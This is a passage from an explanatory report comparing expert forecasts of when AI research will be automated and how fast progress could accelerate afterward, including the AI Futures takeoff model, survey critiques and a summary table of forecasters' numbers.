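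Another question asked respondents to predict what share of the panel would eventually choose each of several scenarios for AI progress, and the institute reported the answers as probabilities. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* argues that a predicted share is not a probability. A respondent would answer 30 per cent for the slow scenario whether they were nearly certain that 30 per cent of the panel would choose it or thought this only slightly more likely than not.

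Interviews are better for learning researchers' reasons than for getting numerical estimates. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) cites two earlier interview studies, one with 8 researchers about the tasks of AI research and when AI might do them, and one with 5 about the bottlenecks that would remain after full automation. These samples are too small to establish what most researchers believe. *When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, describes a basic split between observers who think full automation is on the way and others who regard AI research tools as a mundane extension of existing software.

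### Forecasts of pace after arrival

Far fewer forecasters give numbers for what follows automation. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) divides the process into three stages. AI first automates programming, then acquires research taste matching the best human researcher's, and finally improves itself without human help. Taste matters most in the later stages because code becomes plentiful while compute for experiments stays scarce, so the project gains most by choosing better experiments.

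The model tests whether improvements in taste alone would make each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed arrive sooner than the last, which is similar to testing whether r is above 1. With Lifland's median inputs, each doubling takes 20 per cent longer than the previous one, but the doublings get faster in 38 per cent of simulations. Takeoff can still be quick in the other simulations because computing power also grows in the model.

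Lifland gave a 30 per cent chance of getting from an automated coder to superintelligence within one year, and a 60 per cent chance within three. With his inputs, the model gave 26 and 43 per cent. He raised the figures mainly because the model omits AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. Someone who expects those effects to be slow has less reason to depart from the model's figures. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added the time needed to train new AI systems to the model, which made takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. This is the generation time that Ord said most models neglect.

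Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives a comparable forecast of the time from when AI can do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs to when AI clearly surpasses the most brilliant people in 90 per cent of fields, though not necessarily with the same system in each field. It gives a 25 per cent chance that this takes less than a year, a 50 per cent chance that it takes less than four years, and a 75 per cent chance that it takes less than ten. Lifland's numbers are similar, but his forecast is more aggressive because his starting point requires only the automation of programming.

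### Who has a stake, and whose forecasts have come due

Clark works for a company that could attract investors by promising rapid progress, though such promises may also attract regulation. Chan's co-authors include Clark and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI. Clark and Chan also both rely partly on METR's time horizons, so their similar dates are weaker confirmation than two independent forecasts would be.

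OpenAI aimed to build an automated research intern by September 2026 and announced that month that it had succeeded, though the company both defined the goal and judged the result.

The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario, *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, and found that by August 2026 progress was about 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in the scenario. The group had been roughly right about the gap between American and Chinese models, but wrong to expect China to have merged its AI projects by mid-2026. It left some older predictions out of this evaluation. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that most of the team considered the scenario's date close to the single most likely year, but Kokotajlo's median had already moved later by publication, so the scenario was not simply the team's central forecast.

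The group's forecasts have changed more through corrections to its model than through new evidence. In December 2025, a rebuilt model moved the forecast arrival of a superhuman coder about five years later. About two of those years came from lowering the estimate of AI's effect on research before that point. The old model did not account for ideas becoming harder to find, and it had a bug. Including experimental compute in the model added about one more year. An assessment that skips those steps could easily be wrong by the same amount.

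Other forecasts have been too cautious. Davidson's takeoff model originally predicted general AI around 2040, but with recent data it predicts the late 2020s or early 2030s, because computing power and algorithms improved faster than he expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes from recent benchmark results that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. These errors concern capabilities and dates. Nobody has a track record of forecasting the pace of progress after full automation, because no such forecast can be checked yet.

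### The forecasts side by side

| Forecaster | Quantity | Number | Disputed step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | Arrival of an automated coder | Median mid-2028 (April 2026) | How large the coding speed-up is and how fast it grows |
| Halstead, AI Futures Project | Arrival of an automated coder by January 2030 | 60% | The same, with more allowance for unknown problems |
| Clark | Arrival of AI able to build its own successor by the end of 2028 | At least 60% | Whether engineering is enough without new ideas |
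| Chan and colleagues | Arrival of AI that automates months-long research projects | Mid-2028, tentatively | Whether test results carry over to real research |
| Kwa, METR | Arrival of more than 99% automation of AI research | Median 2032 | How much each gain in capability adds to the automation share |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Arrival of general AI, if before 2100 | Median 2050 | How soon AI masters work outside AI research |
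| METR pilot, experts | Pace: threefold faster growth of effective compute before 2029 | 20% | Whether AI able to replace researchers would speed up progress |
| METR pilot, superforecasters | The same | 8% | The same, and whether AI can do month-long projects |
| Lifland, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* | Pace: automated coder to superintelligence | 30% within 1 year, 60% within 3 | How fast research taste improves, and how much the chip loops add |
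| Astral Codex Ten | Pace: most knowledge work to beyond human genius | 25% within 1 year, 50% within 4, 75% within 10 | How quickly AI improves beyond human level |
| Chan and colleagues | Pace: time to tenfold faster progress after full automation | About 1.5 years, if r stays at its estimated level | Whether r stays above 1 with limited experimental compute |
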